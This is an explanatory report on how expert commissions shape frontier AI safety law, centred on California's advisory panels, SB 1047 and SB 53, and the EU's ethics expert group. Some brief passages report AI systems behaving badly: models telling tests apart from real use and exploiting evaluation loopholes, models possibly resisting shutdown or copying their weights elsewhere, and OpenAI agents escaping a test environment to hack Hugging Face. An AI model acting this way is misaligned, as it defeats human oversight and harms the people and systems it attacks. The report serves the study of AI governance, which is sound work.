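# How Expert Commissions Draft and Pass Frontier AI Safety Rules, and What Makes the Rules Acceptable

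## What an expert commission is and why governments appoint one

An expert commission is a temporary group of unelected people whom a government appoints for their expertise, either to advise on rules or to write them. It may also be called a panel, working group or committee. Since 2023, governments have set up several for frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

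The newest case is in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency in September 2026 to work out, with national experts, how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The agency consulted four outsiders, named in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), and released its report on 18 November. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that by the end of that month Newsom's staff had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed within 30 days, before he left office.

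The new legislature meets on 7 December for about two hours and then goes into recess until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), thought a special session before then unlikely. Newsom estimates, in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), that leaving the matter to his successor would delay it by five or six months. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom now plans an executive order so that state agencies can start preparing for rules the legislature has not yet passed.

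### What the rules regulate, and why legislators want help

Frontier AI safety rules mostly require developers to take precautions and to show that they have taken them. A typical example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or *SB 53*. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those who fail to comply. Who counts as a large developer depends on a threshold, which is the amount of computing power, revenue or another measure above which a rule applies.

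Frontier AI safety rules target catastrophic risk, the risk that one event will cause very large loss of life or damage. Each law sets its own thresholds. California's law covers a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Audits and shutdown powers go further than SB 53. Under an audit rule, a state-approved outside body, called an independent verification organisation, tests whether a developer meets safety standards. Newsom signed a law on these bodies in September 2026, and the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. A shutdown rule requires developers to be able to stop their own models in an emergency, or lets the state order them to do so. The 2026 report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement,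 the use of AI systems to develop more capable successors with little or no human input.

All of these are hard to put into a statute, even though each fits into a sentence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A law that only required developers to test before release might therefore let through models that behave well only during tests. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes several problems with shutdown: the model may resist, or copy its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to another machine, or outsiders may gain access to the controls. He adds that a cap on AI research done by AI needs a definition of "AI research" that companies cannot escape by relabelling the work. Wiblin campaigns for strong rules, but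 someone who wanted weak ones would face the same drafting problem.

Legislators can question company executives and experts directly, as California's lawmakers did at a committee hearing in October 2026 (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). But they get answers only to the questions they think to ask, and the executives know their own models far better than the legislators do. Public bodies seldom have the staff to close that gap in knowledge. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to a United Nations panel whose findings are summarised in NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*.

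Deciding when to act makes this problem worse. Policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and his co-authors call this an "evidence dilemma".

Still, only part of a commission's job is technical. Machine-learning expertise cannot settle whether a catastrophe begins at 50 deaths or at 500, because that is a judgement about what people should have to tolerate. The 2026 report covers only catastrophic risk, and its omission of automated discrimination, job loss and the safety of children is a choice of subject rather than a finding. Governments hope to quiet political argument over such choices by presenting them as matters of measurement, evidence and engineering. Presenting a rule in this way, instead of as a matter of interests or values, is called "technical framing".

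### Four kinds of expert body

The most useful way to tell expert bodies apart is by what they produce. A commission's mandate, the written instruction that sets its questions, deadline and powers, limits what it can produce.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they presented evidence without making specific policy recommendations. They took comments from civil society groups and from the companies whose products they were assessing, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

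The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work on a wider subject. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve three-year terms. Its *Preliminary Report*, of 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due before a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

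That is fast for a body modelled in part, as TRT World noted, on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments take six to seven years. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, weighs the trade-offs of speed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The long climate cycle allows extensive review of drafts, and governments approve the summary for policymakers. The AI panel gives up some of that review, and some of governments' ownership of the findings, to keep up with its subject. Governments can also welcome an evidence report without acting on it.

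California's working group of 2024–2025 advised legislators on what a law should contain. KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) summarized the group's draft as calling for disclosure of risks, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and a review of whether the state needs a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), informed SB 53. Legislators choose the wording of a law and may drop any recommendations they dislike.

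In the European Union, independent expert chairs wrote the text of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies may follow to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code commits to the experts' exact wording, so it has reason to argue over every word.

**Standing regulation.** A permanent body of experts can also hold powers of its own, though it is then no longer a temporary commission as described above. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no experience of political campaigns, proposed such a body on 1 December 2025 in ballot initiative 25-0034A1. His California AI Safety Commission would have had seven appointed members with expertise in fields such as AI safety, the economics of technological change or corporate governance.

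The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on budgets, described the proposed commission's powers, which went well beyond those in SB 53. The commission would have certified companies' protection plans every year, issued emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delayed an expansion of an AI system's capabilities. It could have fined a company up to 20 percent of its Californian revenue. Executives could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation and, for certain wilful conduct, two to six years in prison. Company fees and penalties would generally have covered the commission's running costs, which the office estimated at tens of millions of dollars a year.

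In February 2026, the California Secretary of State cleared the measure to collect the 546,651 signatures it needed. Oldham withdrew it later that month, before it reached voters (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*). He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI" (SFist, 2026, *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI*). OpenAI had asked the state's campaign-ethics watchdog to look into his connections in the technology industry; his stepsister held a senior job at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Anthropic denied any link to the measure and also opposed it.

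Oldham told reporters that he wrote the text himself with help from chatbots and never intended a serious campaign, so the episode is poor evidence of whether Californians would accept a regulator of this kind. It is also an unusual case of opposition. Organised opposition means companies, trade associations, campaign groups and political funds acting together to stop or weaken a rule, but in this case, on Oldham's account, pressure from mainly one company was enough.

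### What a government gets from its experts

Christina Boswell, a political scientist, has used European immigration policy to test the usual explanation for commissioning research, which is that it leads to better policy. *The political functions of expert knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) separates three functions. Knowledge is instrumental when officials use it to solve a problem. It is legitimising when being seen to draw on experts strengthens an organisation's standing and its claim to resources or to a field of policy. It is substantiating when it lends authority to a position that the organisation already holds and others contest. *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2009) argues that policymakers are just as likely to value research for the second and third functions as for the first.

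Newsom's mandate of September 2026 shows traces of all these functions. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of amendments, rather than openly asking what to do, and named four that the answer had to cover, including a "kill switch" and auditors stationed inside the laboratories. That looks like substantiation (and like technical framing). He then presented the result in Washington as a template for federal rules, which fits the legitimising function well enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* observed that the timing was opportune for a likely presidential contender. But the report also contained proposals that were not on his list, most notably the cap on recursive self-improvement, and a governor who wanted only an endorsement would have had little use for them. It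 seems a reasonable, if rough, test of instrumental use to check whether a commission proposes anything its sponsor did not ask for.

Delay is a fourth possible use, not on Boswell's list. A government can meet a demand for action without acting while a commission sits. California may be an example. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher safety bill and convened experts. He revived parts of the vetoed bill two years later, in September 2026, after a run of incidents with AI agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

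The dates are weak evidence that Newsom appointed the experts in order to delay. SB 53 drew on their work and became law in the interval, which would be unlikely if the government had commissioned the report to bury the subject. The 2026 panel had less than two months, and Newsom then pressed the legislature to hurry. Still, a government that did want to stall could always cite the evidence dilemma as a respectable reason.

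### Why anyone else should accept the result

The public can reject a report that suits the government that ordered it. Political scientists distinguish three reasons people accept a rule. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, where people accept a rule because they were represented in making it, from output legitimacy, where they accept it because it works. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, or process legitimacy in plainer terms, where they accept it because the procedure between input and output was fair and open.

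Expert commissions start with little input legitimacy, which comes from public participation in a decision. Oldham's initiative was amateurish, but it would have put an AI regulator to a statewide vote, a form of public approval that expert panels lack. The UN panel tries to make up for this by including members from every region.

The *International AI Safety Report* does fairly well on process because it lists its reviewers by name and states who had the final say over the text. The UN panel started with a weaker process. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. He also describes a tension that better rules would not remove. Heavy government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, but governments may ignore the findings of a panel that is cut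 off from them.

Output legitimacy depends on events. SB 53 was in force in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, Newsom was asking for a wider definition of the incidents companies must report, to cover losses of control like that one. The law had a gap where the public would most have expected a rule, however carefully experts had prepared it.

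Regulatory capture means steering a rule or rule-maker towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. It damages acceptance on all three grounds, and AI is unusually exposed to it because industry pays for so much of the research. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties justify suspicion but do not prove capture, which would require evidence that the panel's conclusions had moved in the industry's favour.

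The mechanism is easier to see with auditors, because the companies they examine are also their customers. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The 2026 report suggests that the state consider assigning the auditors itself.

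## Setting the mandate and choosing the members

A government determines much of a commission's independence before the first meeting, when it writes the mandate and picks the members. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because anyone who dislikes the final report can point to them.

### Which questions, and how much time

In September 2024, Newsom asked three co-leads for "workable guardrails" on generative AI, based on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading. His announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), listed no specific proposals, so the co-leads set the scope themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes no position on any bill. It also leaves out jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. The co-leads attribute these omissions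 to their understanding of the governor's request.

An open question like this lets experts find problems the sponsor has missed, but it also lets them stop at general principles. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that the March 2025 draft mostly urged the state to wait and see, with little direction for lawmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had backed the bill Newsom vetoed, told CalMatters that the draft seemed like progress, but he too wanted more specific proposals.

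The 2026 mandate, which named four amendments, was much tighter. But the State of California's order introduced them with the words "including at least", which made the list a minimum. A closed list would have kept out the cap on recursive self-improvement.

The order did not cover what the amendments would cost or how they would affect smaller developers. The usual weakness of a narrow mandate is that opponents can later raise a question it left out, and the commission has no answer ready.

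Deadlines involve a similar trade-off. The co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had no published deadline, so they set their own. Their *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024) scheduled a draft for the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by summer. They met both dates. Twenty-four named reviewers commented on the draft, and then the public commented for three weeks. The drawback was that California had no replacement in force until January 2026 for the bill its governor vetoed in September 2024.

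In 2026, the experts had 54 days from 23 September, when Newsom announced their names, to the 16 November deadline. That pace made sense after a summer of incidents with AI agents, and with the governor about to leave office. But the order didn't provide for a public draft. Objections that people would have raised during a comment period, while the text was still easy to change, may now come up in the legislature instead.

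### Who writes the final text

The 2025 report lists its contributors by role, so a reader who distrusts a passage at least knows whose work it is. It had three co-leads, two lead writers, five senior advisers and a writing group of 13. All 23 came from the co-leads' institutions (Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and contributed in a personal capacity.

Responsibility is harder to trace in 2026. Newsom ordered a state agency to submit the recommendations "in consultation with national experts", and his release, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), described the four experts as having "advised on this report". But CalMatters wrote that the panel drew up the recommendations. There is a good case for having an agency write them, since its staff know the existing statutes and answer to an elected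 governor. The danger is that the experts' reputations lend authority to wording they did not control. If one of the proposals fails, the agency and the experts can also blame each other.

Neither of Newsom's mandates provided for published dissent. A unanimous report is harder for opponents to attack, and members may compromise more readily if nobody can file a minority opinion. Norway's advisory commissions, by contrast, routinely print minority remarks in their reports, so legislators can see where the experts disagreed and judge how much a recommendation depends on values. Suppressing dissent does not end the disagreement, as the European Commission found in 2019.

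### The quarrel over "red lines"

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. It had 52 members, including Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. The group published a draft that December. It took comments until 1 February, according to AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019.

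Metzinger's job in the group was to work out the "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never permit. He worked with a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando, and their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, then gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. He said many industry representatives, along with other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published text used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result "ethical white-washing" and accused companies of cultivating ethical debate to delay binding law.

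Metzinger (2019) had already made the complaint before the guidelines came out, in slides for a European Parliament event. He described the text as "strongly industry-dominated" and counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* included lobby groups in the industry share, which brought it to 26 of 52, and noted that Ala-Pietilä sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. It also reported criticism from Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumers in the group. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who was not in the group, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he had helped Metzinger with passages that were later removed, and that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

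The industry side saw the same membership as a strength. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), the trade association's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, called the guidelines a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had agreed on them. She spoke on the day of publication and was not answering Metzinger directly. She had also helped produce the guidelines, as co-rapporteur for their assessment list, the checklist that companies were to try out.

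Metzinger himself gave a better defence when he said that he was "not proud" of the compromise but still thought it the best text on the subject in the world (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*). If he was right, the group produced something useful despite its mixed membership.

The change of wording is on the public record, but the account of who pressed for it comes mostly from Metzinger, who lost the argument. By his own count, company members lacked a majority, so they needed allies, and he says they had some. The label "industry-dominated" therefore seems fair if it means that company members were the largest bloc, but it is less convincing as an explanation of every deletion.

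The guidelines did not settle the question either, because they were voluntary and could not have banned anything. The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, did prohibit social scoring, but it exempts military systems and so does not restrict autonomous weapons. Between the guidelines and the Act, the Commission again disappointed some of its advisers. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it wrote its 2020 White Paper on AI. Companies did not need to capture the group if the Commission, its sponsor, could ignore it.

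### Who picks the members, and how to count their ties

Newsom chose the experts himself both times. Having one person appoint the members is quick and makes responsibility clear, but any suspicion of that person then extends to the members. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that the veto had added to criticism that the governor sided too often with Meta, Google and other technology companies. It also reported that Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding.

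The European Commission used open calls for both the High-Level Expert Group and the chairs of the code of practice. Open calls bring in more candidates, though officials still make the final choice. A legislature could fill some of the seats, which would protect a commission from the charge that it works for the governor. But legislators may pick loyalists and bring party disputes into the commission.

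The table below counts a member as having an industry tie if a published biography lists a past or present job, directorship or founding role at a technology company. The numbers are minimums. For the High-Level Expert Group, the table uses Metzinger's count of members who came from companies, which leaves out academics with earlier company jobs.

| Panel | Size | Deadline | Author of the text | Members' industry ties | Disclosure rule |
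|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group, 2018–2019 | 52 | March 2019; published in April | The group | 23 of 52, or 26 with lobby groups | Public declarations of interests from members serving in a personal capacity |
| California co-leads, 2024–2025 | 3 | None published; the co-leads aimed for summer 2025 | Co-leads and 20 colleagues | 2 of 3 (Li, Chayes) | None in the announcement |
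| EU code chairs and vice-chairs, 2024–2025 | 13 | 2 May 2025; published in July | Chairs and vice-chairs | At least 2 of 13 (Bengio, Oliver) | Independence as a criterion for selection |
| California advisers, 2026 | 4 | 16 November 2026 | State agency, advised by the four | At least 2 of 4 (Goldman, Hadfield) | None in the order |

The number of industry ties depends heavily on how they are counted. Newsom's 2024 announcement gave only public and academic posts for the co-leads, so a reader relying on it would count none. But Fei-Fei Li had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud and had founded an AI company, and Jennifer Chayes had spent more than two decades at Microsoft.

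*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced the four advisers. It mentioned Jason Goldman's early work at Google and Twitter, but not that Gillian Hadfield had been a policy adviser to OpenAI until 2023.

Some interests are not financial. In 2019, Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private bodies to oversee AI companies. Newsom's mandate gave a central role to independent verification organisations, a closely related idea. Hadfield's expertise is a good reason to consult her, but she is less likely than a newcomer to conclude that the whole approach is a mistake. Declaring past policy proposals would let readers take that into account.

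The field is small, so the same people are often involved in several panels. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of California's 2025 report, and Anka Reuel, a member of its writing group, were also vice-chairs for the EU code. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung reviewed the Californian draft while holding posts on the EU code. Hadfield reviewed the same draft and became an adviser the following year. Agreement between two of these panels is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones.

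### Fei-Fei Li and SB 1047

Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day he named the co-leads. Less than eight weeks earlier, Li (2024) had argued against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*. She objected to holding the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model. She expected the "kill switch" to scare off programmers who build on openly released models, which would in turn hurt universities, because they depend on such models. She also called the bill's thresholds for computing power and training cost arbitrary. She offered to work with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on a better one.

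Fortune (2024) described her as a vocal opponent of the bill and reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that her article mentioned neither the company nor its backing by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill four days before her article appeared. Lovely also called her claim about the kill switch false, and the bill's text supports him, since the shutdown duty covered only models that the developer still controlled.

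None of this shows that the investors shaped her opinion. Many academics who worked with open models shared her worries, and almost any prominent AI researcher would have had a view on the bill by that autumn. Bengio (2024) defended the bill in a reply to her in the same magazine nine days later. The fairer criticism is that Newsom made one of the bill's best-known opponents a co-lead and gave no well-known supporter an equal place. Bengio joined later, as one of the 24 reviewers.

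The finished report departed from Li's article on at least one point. She had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary, whereas the report describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary". Wiener praised the draft. However, none of the report's eight principles calls for a shutdown capability, the part of the bill she had attacked most sharply. The omission has other possible explanations, since the governor had just vetoed the bill, and there are no public minutes to settle the question. The title page lists only Li's Stanford affiliation. If she had declared her holdings and her earlier position at the front of the report, readers could have weighed the omission for themselves.

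### Tino Cuéllar and Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, raises the opposite problem, because his company tie came after his service. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment when he co-led the working group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic.

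On 4 August 2026, Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, a paid job overseeing policy and relations with governments. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reported that he would leave two Stanford posts on 10 August, one of which he had started only the month before. By November he was commenting for Anthropic on the next panel's recommendations.

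The sequence is awkward for California. The 2025 report concerned companies like Anthropic and informed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, as Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* noted. Anthropic also listed the working group among Cuellar's qualifications when it hired him. Still, the trust seat came seven months after the report, and the job more than 13 months after it. There is no public evidence that either was in prospect while he was drafting. The report also asked companies to disclose more and accept outside evaluation, which would be an unlikely way to seek a job at one of them, though less unlikely at a company that markets itself on safety.

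The case does show a gap in the rules. A declaration of interests made on appointment could not have disclosed a job that did not yet exist. A cooling-off period could have covered it, if it was long enough. One year from the final report would have delayed the trust seat but not the job. Longer bans would make recruitment harder, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them would refuse a short, part-time public appointment that barred them from working for their most likely employers for years.

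### Rules on balance and openness

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets general rules for groups that advise the US president or federal agencies. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and the appointing authority must take steps to prevent undue influence by special interests or by itself. Each committee must have a charter, keep minutes, and make its working papers available. Its meetings are normally announced in advance and open to the public.

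Separate ethics laws cover members' financial interests. Members who serve as individual experts usually file confidential financial reports, but those representing an industry or a union usually do not, because their interests are already known. The duty to balance the membership is the weakest of these rules, because federal judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce it.

The Act does not apply to a panel that advises a state governor. California's own open-meetings law, the Bagley-Keene Act, covers some advisory bodies and commissions that a governor creates by executive order. It is debatable whether that law covered either AI group, because Newsom convened the co-leads through a press release, and in his 2026 order he told an agency to consult experts without formally creating a commission. State rules on financial disclosure generally exempt people who only give advice.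 A governor can therefore avoid most of these duties by the way he sets up the group.

The High-Level Expert Group had more formal protection under the European Commission's general rules for expert groups, which call for balanced membership as far as possible, public agendas and minutes, and declarations of interests from people appointed in a personal capacity. The chairs of the EU code worked under separate terms written by the Commission.

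The rules helped outsiders follow the quarrel in the High-Level Expert Group, though they did not prevent it. Critics could count the company members because the Commission published the members' names and whom they represented. Similar rules in California would have created a record of who argued for leaving out a shutdown rule in 2025, but they would not have affected Cuéllar's later move.

### When academics take the seats

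One possible remedy is to replace company representatives with academics, which is roughly what California did. Norway has tried something similar for much longer. Its governments have long prepared major reforms through temporary commissions, which traditionally included civil servants, academics and organisations such as unions and employers' associations.

*Advisory commissions, academic expertise and democratic legitimacy* (Christensen and Holst, 2017) found that academics had become more common as members and chairs of these commissions over several decades, and that the commissions' reports relied more on published research. An argument in such a commission increasingly has to withstand specialists' scrutiny, which should weed out weak factual claims. The membership and citation figures don't show whether the resulting policies were any better.

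Appointing academics instead of interest-group representatives may also leave the rules with fewer defenders. A union or trade association that has bargained over a text has a reason to defend it afterwards and to persuade its own members to accept it. A professor can vouch for the evidence but cannot commit anyone else to the result. Academics also have biases, since each discipline favours certain remedies, and this bias is harder to spot than an employer's name on a membership list.

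The Norwegian comparison is also limited for frontier AI because academics in Norway seldom depend on the organisations they displace. Li, by contrast, had a company while holding a Stanford chair. A government that wants independent members has to ask candidates about outside income, research funding and recent employers, whatever their title.

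## How California's 2025 expert report became a law

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required AI developers to prevent disasters. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, mostly requires them to publish their plans for preventing them. The working group's report came out between the veto and the signing, and legislators said the new bill was meant to carry out its recommendations.

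### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

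Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

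In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and said that bad actors should face severe consequences. But he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

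Answering these objections would require opposite changes to SB 1047. The law would have to be broader to cover small but dangerous models, but narrower to spare basic functions. Asking experts for evidence postponed the choice between the two.

### From the veto to the final report

The co-leads published their draft on 18 March 2025, and many public comments on it concerned outside evaluation of models. Commenters said that the field was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators had difficulty getting access to the models. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, quotes the co-leads' summary of this feedback.

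The technology also changed before the final version came out in June. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic reported adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites both as part of the growing evidence of severe risk. The co-leads knew of these warnings because the companies chose to publish them, which illustrates the co-leads' case for requiring disclosure.

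The report mentioned bills in New York and Illinois that would have made companies publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits, but it took no position on these or any other bills. That left Wiener to decide how to turn the report's principles into law.

### How the report argues

The co-leads had to justify rules against catastrophes that had not happened, so they broadened what counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage, and that policymakers can also learn from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries.

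The report used the history of the internet to argue for acting early. Researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s, but the first networks served a small, trusted community and had little protection built in. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count the machines online. It spread beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed were by then part of the internet's design, so they persisted as it became a commercial network.

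The other two main cases concern concealment. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, yet the company publicly called such projections speculative. The co-leads concluded that disclosure is necessary but not enough, because a company can still distort the evidence. They argued that someone independent must also check the company's claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

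These cases are suggestive evidence about AI at best. In all three, earlier action would probably have helped, and none involves a technology that alarmed regulators and then proved harmless, so they cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right. The co-leads also cautioned that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. The cases better support a narrower claim, that companies can know more about the dangers of their products than they tell the public. That is a reason to require disclosure even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

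But a developer can disclose only what it has found, so the report recommends that outsiders test models as well. Thousands of people are willing to do this, far more than any company employs to test its models. They come from more varied backgrounds, which helps them find problems the developer has missed, and they can be free of commercial ties to it. The co-leads also expected companies to compete on safety once outsiders had verified their results and the public could compare them.

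Because testing will still miss some problems, the report proposes a system for reporting harm after release, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Governments already collect such reports in other fields, on medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

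The report compares measures for setting thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether a rule applies to it, how easily anyone can take the measurement, and whether outsiders can verify it. Among measures of the resources used to build a model, the co-leads leaned towards training compute, the number of calculations used in training, because dataset size and money spent are hard to compare between developers. But they recommended it only as an easy first filter to identify companies that may need closer scrutiny.

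One reason for caution was that the relationship between compute and what a model can do keeps changing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing than before, and models were also improving through extra computing at the time of use. A fixed threshold would go out of date. The co-leads pointed to the EU's AI Act, which starts from 10^25 calculations but lets the regulator consider other measures, such as the number of users. They urged policymakers to make it possible to replace the measure as well as update the number.

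### What SB 53 enacted

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July 2025, after the final report, Wiener expanded it to cover safety plans and incident reports, then accepted amendments from the Assembly's privacy committee. The table compares the amended July version with the final law.

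| What the report recommended | What SB 53 enacted | What legislators weakened or dropped between July and September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and risk assessments | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Public assessments of models in internal use became confidential summaries for the state; developers no longer have to disclose whether they can shut down their models |
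| Have independent outsiders evaluate models | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Annual independent audits from 2030 |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering risks that break no law | Protects employees responsible for critical-incident risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act | Protection for contractors, including outside testers |
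| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report critical safety incidents; members of the public may | Reports of stolen model weights or loss of control where nobody is hurt; reports that a model has reached a dangerous capability for the first time |
| Fit thresholds to the policy's goals and keep them adaptable | Thresholds for compute and revenue, with yearly advice to legislators on updating them | The Attorney General's power to change the definition of a large developer; the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million |
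| Focus on the risk that AI adds to existing technology | Excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form | Nothing; the September amendments added this exclusion |

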